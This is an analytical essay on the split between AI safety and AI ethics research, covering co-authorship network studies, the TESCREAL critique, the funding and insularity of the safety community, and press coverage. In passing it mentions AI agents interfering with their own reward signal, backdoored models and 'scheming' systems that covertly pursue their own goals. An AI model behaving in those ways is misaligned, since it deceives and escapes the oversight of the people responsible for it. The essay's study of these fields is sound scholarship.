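Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of their 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords matched 41 per cent of the papers they should have excluded, and the ethics keywords matched 56 per cent. Roytburg and Miller therefore used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90 per cent of them.

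Each paper's score is its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of keywords from both lists. Papers that score 1 count as safety papers (2,874), those that score 0 as ethics papers (2,959), and those in between as mixed (609). Authors get labels in the same way, based on the scores of all their papers.

These labels describe topics, not beliefs. The language model's instructions listed a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content as an example of safety research, but someone who develops such a method may think that extinction from AI is science fiction. Likewise, a paper on detecting hate speech can count as ethics even if its authors have never read any AI ethics. The network therefore shows how far apart two research areas are, which is only loosely related to how far apart believers and sceptics are.

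### Homophily and its chance baseline

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorships among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers stayed inside one community. This share measures homophily, the tendency to form ties within one's own group.

Whether 83.1 per cent is high depends on the sizes of the groups. Suppose half of all researchers work on safety and half on ethics, and everyone chooses collaborators at random. Half of all co-authorships will then be within one group, so homophily is 50 per cent. If 70 per cent work on safety and 30 per cent on ethics, a random pair will both be in safety 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both in ethics 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Homophily is then 58 per cent, although nobody prefers their own side. With a 90/10 split it would be 82 per cent, so a finding of 83.1 per cent would be only about one percentage point above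 chance.

*Mind the Gap!* counts 1,233 purely safety authors and 1,003 purely ethics authors among those with at least two papers. With groups this close in size, about 51 per cent of collaborations would fall within a group by chance. The observed share is roughly two thirds of the way from there to complete separation. Roytburg and Miller also compared it with networks in which they had shuffled the authors' labels or rearranged the collaborations at random, and found that chance was very unlikely to produce a share as high.

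The remaining 2,328 authors, 51 per cent, are mixed, and the paper does not explain how it counted them. It describes the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side, but this description must be incomplete. Under its definitions, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because that paper would count towards both their scores and make at least one of them mixed. Every collaboration across the divide must therefore involve a mixed author.

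Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to the nearer side, because the paper's other figures fit a division into only two groups. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. For every 100 collaborations within safety, these percentages imply about 36 between the two groups and 77 within ethics. That puts 177 of 213 collaborations within one group, or 83.1 per cent, which is exactly the published figure. If so, many of the people counted in the 83.1 per cent have written for both sides, or at least used both vocabularies.

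Labelling authors by their papers also raises measured homophily automatically. Suppose every researcher writes three papers, chooses each topic by tossing a coin, and is labelled by the majority topic. If two of them write a safety paper together, each will count as a safety researcher unless both of that person's other papers are about ethics, which has a probability of one in four. The two will therefore share a label 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), not 50 per cent, even though neither cares which field a collaborator comes from. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, but Roytburg and Miller could do so by shuffling the papers' topics and then relabelling the authors.

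Some separation would almost certainly remain after that correction, since 83.1 is well above 62.5. But people who study the same thing tend to write papers together in every science. It would help to know the figure for two neighbouring areas whose researchers have no quarrel, such as computer vision and speech recognition. If it were also about 83 per cent, the split between safety and ethics would look like ordinary specialisation.

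### The authors in between

Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0 per cent of these chains, and the best-connected 5 per cent were on 88.1 per cent. Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between the fields depends on a few people.

A few authors do lie on most of the chains connecting researchers, but this is hardly specific to safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 1 per cent of authors were still on 52.9 per cent of the chains and the top 5 per cent on 86.4 per cent. Prolific authors connect most pairs of researchers in any such network. Roytburg and Miller also call the connections extremely fragile, because the share passing through the top 1 per cent fell to zero once the 100 best-connected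 authors were removed. It also fell to zero in both kinds of randomised network.

The distances between researchers are also smaller than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" suggests. A chain of at most five co-authorship links connects 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. For pairs of ethics researchers the figure is only 15.0 per cent, so ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. Safety researchers are more tightly connected, with a figure of 23.6 per cent.

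### Shared problems, separate papers

Researchers who never work together may still work on the same problems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended an earlier collection of safety papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, some of it not peer-reviewed.

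Both sets of papers deal with opaque systems, results that others cannot reproduce, misleading benchmarks and weak governance, but they often approach these problems differently. On models that anyone can download and modify, for example, ethics papers tend to focus on who is liable for the harm, and safety papers on how to prevent misuse. Racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal automated decisions come up almost entirely in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk, hidden "backdoors" in models and systems that improve themselves come up almost entirely in the safety papers.

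Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had a language model score each paper on how much it discusses the other field's positions and how much it combines ideas from both fields. They used the two scores to sort the papers into four categories.

| Category | What the paper does | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Neither discusses the other field in any depth nor combines the two | 96.0% | 94.8% |
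| Radical confrontation | Discusses the other field without combining the two | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Combines ideas without discussing the other field's positions | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Does both | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Some of these names are stronger than the scores justify. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but AI ethics is irrelevant to a paper about classifying blurred photographs, so omitting it is not a refusal. A polite, well-argued criticism of the other field would count as radical confrontation. The scores are also uncertain. Human and model judgements agreed only moderately at first, and agreement became substantial after the two researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

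Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to criticise the other field without adopting any of its ideas, though the counts were only 26 papers and about six. Safety papers were more likely to borrow ethical concerns without discussing what ethics researchers think about them, which ethics researchers might reasonably find more irritating than open disagreement.

The two communities sometimes agree when they engage with each other. About one in seven of the 163 papers outside the disengagement category discuss competition between developers, and most of those agree that it undermines precautions. The racing argument therefore has some support in both communities, even among people who would never sign a statement about extinction.

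### The boundary of "safety"

Estimates of the amount of AI safety research depend heavily on what counts as safety. *Mind the Gap!* includes 2,874 papers purely on safety, *Bridging the Gap* includes 1,780, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), includes 383. The three studies cover different years and venues, and they also use different criteria for safety papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* searched two databases of published research for AI papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It then excluded papers that did not clearly give the need for safe AI as a motive or that applied only to one narrow use.

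That boundary excludes most papers that have not been through peer review but includes a great deal of ordinary engineering. The most common of the review's eight types of risk is "noise and outliers", which covers problems such as an image classifier failing because some of its training labels were wrong. The least common is undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that interfere with their own reward signal. A few papers in that category discuss existential risk directly.

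*AI Safety for Everyone* concludes that equating AI safety with existential risk misdescribes the field, puts off researchers with other motives and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt that AI will kill everyone. The first conclusion partly follows from how the review searched for papers. Its search terms included "robust", which brings in work on robust classifiers, and it left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, online forums that it calls central platforms for discussing AI safety in some communities. A search of those forums would make existential risk look like the main subject.

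If we use the broad definition and treat every safety paper as a sign of agreement, we will overestimate how many researchers adopt AI safety arguments. The narrow definition misses people who work on the same technical problems for other reasons. An engineer who makes a self-driving car recognise pedestrians in fog, for example, is doing safety research without accepting any argument about catastrophe.

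### The case against AI safety

Ethics researchers who complain that AI safety distracts from present harms mean that it takes money and talent as well as attention. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", in which fairness must wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. Opinion research can address the separate question of whether talk of extinction distracts the public. Some of the ethics papers in *Bridging the Gap* raise a different objection, that fears of losing control assume systems that work, whereas many deployed systems fail at the task their makers advertise.

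Critics of AI safety also object to who makes the decisions. When a system behaves badly, safety researchers often say that its designers gave it the wrong objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask who chose the objective and who benefits from it. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of AI safety's treatment of Black people, objects that leading AI companies design their safety frameworks internally rather than through democratic deliberation or consultation with communities. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson called the Center for AI Safety's statement "openly regulatory interference".

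### The case against AI ethics

The safety side mainly argues that if there is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone, preventing that matters more than making hiring software fair, because it would save more people, including the victims of unfair hiring. Longtermists, who regard improving the distant future as a key moral priority, also count all the people who would otherwise never be born. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that this ranking depends on the arguments that AI poses an existential risk. If those arguments are weak, present harms from AI, poverty, global health and climate change all become relatively more important.

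A second criticism, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument", is that ethics researchers make demands that nobody can implement. An engineer told to make a model "just" or "inclusive" may not know which part of the training process to change. For this argument, Roytburg and Miller cite a review of practical difficulties in responsible AI and an article called "The uselessness of AI ethics". They cite nothing by a leading advocate of AI safety, so it is unclear how many safety researchers would put it this way. The argument also leaves out a lot of practical work by ethics researchers, such as methods for detecting bias and standard documents that describe a dataset or a model and its limitations. "Human values", which safety researchers want systems to follow, is also not obviously more precise than "justice".

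Each of these arguments could be right about some of the other side's work. The dispute about priorities is harder to settle, because doing so requires estimating how likely catastrophe is and deciding how much weight future people deserve.

### The TESCREAL critique

A more radical criticism concerns the safety community's origins. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are overlapping movements whose members hope to use technology to transform humanity, create superhuman intelligence and spread through space. Rationalists try to improve their own reasoning. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that ranks causes by the estimated good they do.

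Gebru and Torres argue that the race to build AGI grew out of this bundle, and that the bundle grew out of eugenics. Torres explains the history in *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of their discussion published by Truthdig. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Some of them imagined a superior species that would replace humanity, and later transhumanists hoped to create it with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. On this account, people who warn that AGI will kill everyone and people who want to build it faster share a vision of paradise, and disagree mainly about how likely disaster is.

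*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. It adds that the movement's systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while its members use the language of safety to evade accountability.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on history. According to their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety. Jaiswal (2025), summarizing the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that they would prefer researchers to build well-scoped systems. Many safety researchers would accept the point about testing, which is close to their own reason for worrying.

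Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share unspoken assumptions, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should choose their leaders by voting. But he or she objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven TESCREAL beliefs as holding them all, when an effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since someone who believes AI might drive us extinct within 30 years has reason to worry about it without caring about the distant future.

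The TESCREAL critique has also drawn a reply from the left. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, objected to the acronym in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast. They had already written an essay that compares the critique to a conspiracy theory and calls for a left-wing futurism. Another reply, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the critics' method to their own ideas, tracing them to a tradition that it says began mainly on the political right and later took its modern form in environmental and anti-globalisation activism.

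Rejecting either side's claims because of their origins would be the genetic fallacy. The TESCREAL account is more useful for explaining who adopts safety arguments. It fits some of the people who first developed them, but it fits ordinary researchers less well. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, even researchers who had hardly thought about the subject typically saw some risk of catastrophe, and probably few of them were cosmists.

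Gebru's account of why she wrote the paper suggests a more ordinary cause of the dispute: competition between disciplines. She told the Truthdig audience that people who feared superintelligence were once on the fringe of her field, so she could avoid them. Then they came to the forefront of funding and new companies, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. A safety researcher who lost a grant to an ethics project might feel much the same.

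### Ideas, venues, careers and funding

Roytburg and Miller think the barriers between AI safety and AI ethics researchers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two communities study so many of the same subjects. The overlap is evidence that they have things to discuss. But two people can both study transparency and still disagree about what it is for, so intellectual differences could also be keeping the communities apart.

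Separate venues are an obvious possible cause of the homophily. Ethics researchers have two large conferences of their own, which supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers in *Mind the Gap!*, about a fifth. Roytburg and Miller could recalculate homophily using only the general conferences, where both communities publish. If it stayed near 83 per cent, separate venues would not be the main cause. They could also calculate it year by year. If the public quarrel over the open letters of 2023 drove the two communities apart, homophily should have risen afterwards.

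Careers probably matter as well. Academics often write with their supervisors and departmental colleagues, and the two fields recruit from different departments. AI ethics draws on law, social science and critical theory, while AI safety draws more on computer science and analytic philosophy. Homophily rose from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, so these authors must collaborate across the two fields more than others do. Established researchers may be freer to risk such collaborations. But people who write more papers also have more chances to write one with somebody from the other field, which could produce the same result.

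Funding is the hardest explanation to assess. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that private funding, lobbying and geopolitical interests may be the main causes of confrontation, but they did not study them. Testing the effect of funding would require recording who paid for each paper and checking whether researchers change collaborators when they change funders. For now, the networks are consistent with all four explanations. Ordinary specialisation, reinforced by separate training and conferences, would be enough to produce most of the pattern without hostility.

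### What co-authorship misses

Researchers read far more people than they co-author with. *Bridging the Gap* reports that 40 per cent of safety papers and 25 per cent of ethics papers refer to the other field at least once. Most of these references are superficial, but they show that many researchers know of the other field's work even if they have never worked with anyone in it. A citation study would capture more of the influence between the fields than a co-authorship study, although people also cite papers they have barely read or want to attack.

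A co-authorship network doesn't show whether researchers privately agree with AI safety arguments. A fairness researcher who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction looks the same in the network as a colleague who thinks the idea is absurd, if both keep publishing about fairness. Two people who write a paper on jailbreaking together may disagree completely about what AI will eventually do.

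Roytburg and Miller's networks also leave out journals, company reports, online forums and papers that had not appeared at a conference. This probably affects safety more than ethics, since safety researchers often publish new work on websites first. Roytburg and Miller also dropped everyone with only one paper in the dataset, 78 per cent of all authors. Many of these would have been students or newcomers, who may be the most open to persuasion. The networks don't record beliefs, and AI Impacts' surveys, which do, don't record collaborators. Asking the people in a co-authorship network about their beliefs twice, a few years apart, would show whether those with co-authors in AI safety become more worried or were already worried when they chose to work together.

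## Studies of the AI safety community and its funding

Researchers have studied the AI safety community's forums, grants and careers to learn how people came to worry about catastrophe and who funded their work on it. The best-known study is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. It describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge and who apply both to policy. *Whose Safety?*, which draws on the study, says the network is held together by a commitment to addressing long-term and catastrophic risk, common methods and overlapping funders.

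### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Ahmed and colleagues' study, which Ahmed presented at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, looks at four "core sites" where the community recruits members and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe these practices but do not count how many people each one recruits, and they deliberately leave out the AI ethics community. They can therefore show how AI safety attracts people and gives claims authority, but not whether it differs from other fields in doing so. Some other fields have similar practices, since economists also circulate papers before peer review and mathematicians also offer prizes.

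The community's main forum is LessWrong, which grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its best-known source of career advice is 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation. Both influence who joins the community and whose opinion counts in it. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, people get into the more selective AI Alignment Forum by earning the trust of existing members, and working as an alignment researcher is not enough. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises 80,000 Hours for mostly featuring researchers, which may lead its audience to conclude that research is the main way to help.

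Forecasts put a date on the danger, so people can plan around it. A doctoral student who expects AGI in two years, rather than in 2060, may feel that she has to leave before finishing her degree. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people with such short timelines may also feel they have no time to write papers.

Research papers bring the community's ideas to people who never read its forums. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter by Campos and Schiff, is about the donors and organisations that try to reduce extreme risks from AI. Campos and Schiff credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with helping to bring the subject into mainstream academia. Roytburg and Miller connect the technical problems in that 2016 paper to older philosophical worries. They link "negative side effects", for example, to the story of the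 AI that makes paperclips. An engineer who has never heard that story can study the side effects of a cleaning robot, and her work will still make the subject look more established.

A prize competition can attract people who would never apply for a job in AI safety. The sponsor chooses the question and the judges, so it can also make the question seem important before anyone has answered it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses open problems in a similar way, inviting mathematicians to choose one "whose language already feels like home". A mathematician could accept because she likes the problem, and think about AI catastrophe only later or not at all.

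Ahmed and colleagues published their study in a special issue on AI and power in the journal *First Monday*. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors as arguing that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer scientists can publish. A paper in such an issue is likely to be critical of the AI safety community, just as posts on the community's own forums are likely to favor it.

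### Effective altruists and expertise

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) compares how effective altruists deal with expertise on tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and AI safety. The AI safety analysis uses 46 interviews conducted between 2016 and 2021 with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism, as well as 15 additional interviews.

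Effective altruists typically rank causes by how large a problem is, how much additional effort would achieve, and how little other people are doing about it. With tropical diseases, they could apply these tests to treatments doctors had already tried, such as bed nets and deworming pills, though they sometimes overruled specialists. One researcher, who had studied philosophy, politics and economics, counted malaria as a neglected disease, although specialists had adopted "neglected" to distinguish other diseases from malaria. With AI safety, the funders thought the relevant expertise hardly existed, so they set out to produce it.

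Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, first refused to support AI safety and later became its most important funder. In 2011 he declined to recommend a grant to MIRI, although he agreed with many of its most controversial views, because, he said, he knew little about AI and few of the people who should know more than he did endorsed MIRI's mission and its ability to carry it out. By 2015 he was running Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and had changed his mind. He now thought that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than MIRI's staff or Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014).

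Open Philanthropy based this decision on what it called a "shallow investigation", which Taillandier and colleagues describe as informal discussions with researchers and investors who had publicly raised the alarm. Those people were likely to say the risk was serious, so talking to researchers who had examined the arguments and rejected them would have been a better test.

In the interviews, a computer science professor who took the argument for AI safety seriously said that he might work on it more if he were a better person, but "if I did, I would stop getting funding" and could no longer support as many students. A graduate student had at first rejected the arguments because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning, but he changed his mind after thinking about how much the welfare of future people matters.

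Interviews can show that such things happen but not how often, so it is unclear how many colleagues the professor speaks for. Taillandier and colleagues also found their interviewees in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London, where the community is strongest, so they would have been less likely to meet people who heard the arguments and lost interest.

Effective altruists disagreed about the turn to AI. A researcher at Open Philanthropy said that the movement's leaders had become more interested in existential risk than many ordinary members were, and that those members might find this out of touch. Another interviewee hoped that the turn was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". If these accounts are typical, the people who controlled the money favoured AI safety before many of the members did.

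### From a student group to OpenAI

Asya, who works on recruitment and training grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), asked several people how they came to their current work. One of them, Gabe, received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk, when he started at Harvard. He joined a group of seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss the subject, and later attended a long workshop in California. The next winter he attended a bootcamp on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. There he got to know people around Constellation, a centre in Berkeley that houses several safety organisations, and then applied for an internship at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. He became director of Harvard's AI safety group, worked with the Alignment Research Center and applied to AI laboratories. Several people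 then convinced him to join OpenAI.

Catherine moved towards policy. She found 80,000 Hours online before university, joined the effective altruism group at Oxford and argued about AI safety with friends she made there. Someone in the group told her to apply for a summer fellowship on the subject. She also did a second fellowship, at the governance institute GovAI, which she found even more useful. When she graduated, she applied to Open Philanthropy.

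Both took a series of small steps into AI safety, and at each one they met people who could suggest the next, so neither had to commit to a career in it at the outset. Friendship makes people more likely to stay. Adam, who also went through the Harvard group and now works at Redwood, made most of his close friends there. Recruits then recruit others, as Gabe did when he took over the student group.

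Asya says that even events that are not especially good can change people's careers, and that this is less true of books and articles. If so, the people someone meets may matter more than the quality of the argument. An event could also change someone's career without changing their beliefs, by showing a person who already worries about AI risk that there are jobs in AI safety.

These stories are a poor guide to the typical participant. Asya chose people she thought were doing important work, and a language model summarised what they told her. In 2023, her team surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four main influences on their careers, 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team funded. University groups were the most common answer, at 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 per cent. Eleven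 per cent named Yudkowsky's writing.

The survey is limited because it left out people who attended the same groups but went into something else. Even if 82 people credit a student group with their careers, we still need to know how many equally interested students at universities without one took up the same work. Respondents may also have wanted to please a team that could fund them, although they listed their influences without being prompted with names.

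Asya defends spending on recruitment with what she calls the multiplier argument, which says that persuading one equally talented friend to spend a career on the problem almost doubles your lifetime contribution. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a post on LessWrong, calls a version of this the "pyramid scheme argument" and points out that if everyone followed it, nobody would do the work itself.

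### The size of the field and its budget

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that AI safety employs the equivalent of 1,100 full-time staff. About 600 do technical research and 500 do other work, such as governance and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the field grew by roughly 40 per cent a year, and its non-technical staff grew fivefold. The author counted organisations that focus on the safety of AGI or contribute significantly to it. A commenter thought dozens were missing, and the author agreed to add those the commenter named. Far more than 1,100 people publish on safety topics, but many of them have no connection with this community.

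Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to the field by 2023. Transformer reports that the foundation gave more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" from January 2024 until late 2025. Yet Asya says that her team, one of three at the foundation that work on AI risk, gave away over $150 million in 2025 alone. The totals probably cover different things, since her team also funds work on other catastrophic risks, and published lists of grants may be incomplete. Her team's 2025 grants alone come to more than $130,000 for each of the 1,100 people in the field, although part of the money pays for students and events.

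Besides Coefficient Giving, *Math for AI safety* lists the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the British government's AI Security Institute as funders. Campos and Schiff think the field still depends on too few wealthy donors. They cite Sam Bankman-Fried, whose FTX Future Fund closed when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in 2022.

### Did funding create the belief?

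One interpretation of this history is that rich donors paid people to worry about extinction, and people who wanted the money came to share the donors' beliefs. Another is that people who were already worried found donors because universities would not pay for the work.

The order of events favours the second interpretation for the founders. Yudkowsky started MIRI in 2000, with a few private donors, to speed up the development of AGI. In 2005 it began working on the dangers instead, after its staff realised that a superintelligence might cause great harm. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and Open Philanthropy's programme followed in 2016. These large grants cannot explain beliefs that people already held a decade earlier. Small donations might explain a little, because MIRI's donors could have stopped giving if it had concluded that AI was harmless.

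There is also good evidence that universities were reluctant to support alignment research. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe", and according to the article, federal funding agencies still have little interest in it. However, universities were more reluctant to fund the work than to be associated with it. Oxford housed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and the University of California, Berkeley set up a centre for safe AI with money from Open Philanthropy.

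Since 2016, funding has probably had more influence. Campos and Schiff say Open Philanthropy's grants let it express its own strategic preferences and ideology throughout the field. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the subject of Gabe's bootcamp. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blames the leaders of Anthropic and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, wrote in 2024 that some academics had adopted the topic because "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Such incentives would affect what people study, but not necessarily whether they expect a catastrophe.

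Most of the evidence about individuals fits a mixture of the two interpretations. In Asya's accounts, Adam had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but didn't expect it in his lifetime, and he grew more worried as language models improved. Aric left a funded workshop persuaded that AI safety was "a big deal". One grantmaker credited a career grant and a fellowship with making them useful much sooner, but would probably have entered the field anyway. Funding may work mainly by reducing what people must give up to act on a belief. A student who is paid to spend a summer on AI safety gives up much less than the professor who expected to lose his grants.

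The bankruptcy of FTX cut funding for AI safety for reasons unrelated to AI, which makes it a limited natural test of whether belief in the arguments depends on money. The field kept growing afterwards, so not everyone's belief depended on Bankman-Fried's funding. But other donors were still giving, and it would be more informative to follow up the people who lost their grants, because the growth figures don't show what happened to them.

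Competitive fellowships offer a better test. Applications to MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that it is almost as hard to get into as Harvard. MATS could compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. If those who missed out soon lost interest in AI risk, places on the programme would be sustaining people's concern about it as well as their careers. If most stayed worried but took other jobs, funding would mainly affect who can afford to work on the problem.

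Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million, and members of the AI safety community disagree about what the grant changed. Campos and Schiff report that some think it helped a dangerous company to succeed. Others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety. Neither side can observe what would have happened without the grant, and the same problem affects any claim about what the community would believe without its donors.

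### Insularity and peer review

Transformer's article argues that a community whose members share funders, offices and friends is likely to mistake agreement for truth. METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, has hired people from the laboratories that build them and from Coefficient Giving. Researchers in the Bay Area often have close friends or partners at those laboratories. Campos and Schiff compare this to environmental activists being close friends with oil executives, and suspect that it discourages funders from supporting work hostile to the industry. Roytburg and Miller found shorter chains of co-authors among safety researchers than among ethics researchers, which fits the complaint to some extent.

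People who expect to find something are also more likely to find it. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, to attempts some 50 years ago to teach apes language. The paper says that claims of rogue behaviour come mostly from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that AGI might be near, and who may over-interpret what models do. It does not rule out scheming. Readers who hope a result is wrong are the best protection against such bias, but a close community has few of them.

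Peer review is supposed to supply outside readers, but many safety researchers avoid it. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that non-academic researchers gave him for not publishing in the usual places: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Researchers who gave the first reason were treating their insularity as a convenience.

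In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) tried to measure the lack of outside checking by coding ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main claim. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random ten would contain none only about one time in eighteen. But a paper can hardly cite a replication of a result it is announcing, so most sciences would score badly on this measure. Navaie acknowledges that nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations. He coded the papers alone and did not include ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison, but he plans a larger study with a second coder.

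Safety researchers reply that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Machine-learning researchers of all kinds now post papers before review, and some reviewers use chatbots to do their reviews. These are good reasons to publish quickly, but researchers can still ask a sceptical outsider to check a result afterwards. For mathematical work, a computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that its assumptions describe a real AI system. *Math for AI safety* describes a collection of machine-checked proofs that also evaluates submitted solutions.

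Another reply, made in *aog's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, is that "scenes" whose members share an intellectual framework can develop original ideas that would seem odd to outsiders. aog also describes two influential clusters with different goals. One, around MIRI and LessWrong, wants to pause or stop AI development, while the other, around Redwood, METR and Anthropic, works on practical safety techniques. This disagreement is evidence against the charge that everyone thinks alike, but it does less to answer the charge that they share assumptions, because both clusters think AI might be extremely dangerous.

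Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, argues that the community is too international and interdisciplinary to dismiss as insular, and that it includes people who stand to lose from regulation. But people from several countries and professions can still rely on the same few funders. Frazier held a fellowship from Tarbell, which Asya names among her team's largest grantees. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, so both a prominent defence of the community and a prominent criticism of it have financial ties to the same foundation. These ties show how widely the foundation's money is spread, but taking it did not stop Transformer from criticising the community.

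Some of the insularity may come from training. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 experts in AI safety, AI ethics and neighbouring fields, and interviewed 17, about research that collects data directly from people. It attributes the experts' differences largely to incompatible ideas of what counts as knowledge and to unfamiliarity with methods such as interviews and behavioural experiments. People who don't know a method can't easily judge work that uses it, even if they don't want to exclude anyone.

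Insularity may also make it harder to persuade outsiders. One reader who agreed with Ford's Transformer article added that people who mostly talk to one another never learn to explain themselves to anyone else. The reader complained that the community offers the public raw technical papers and calculations about billions of future lives, but few human stories.

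## Press coverage and public opinion

Few people outside the field read LessWrong or machine-learning papers, so most come across AI safety arguments in the news or hear about them from somebody who did. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research since the 1940s in which conversations with respected members of a community were the main influence on how people voted. Because such conversations are hard to record and newspaper articles are easy to collect, researchers know more about what the press prints than about how people pass it on.

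### News coverage

In a content analysis, researchers sort articles into categories and count them, so the results depend heavily on the categories. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises two examples. Fast and Horvitz combined keywords with measures of positive and negative tone across 30 years of the *New York Times*, and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. Another study proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that AI should advance as fast as possible), immediate societal risks and balanced risks. If an article reported the 2023 statement on extinction and then quoted a critic who called it hype, a keyword search for "extinction" would find the article, but a researcher using the four narratives might file it under balanced risks.

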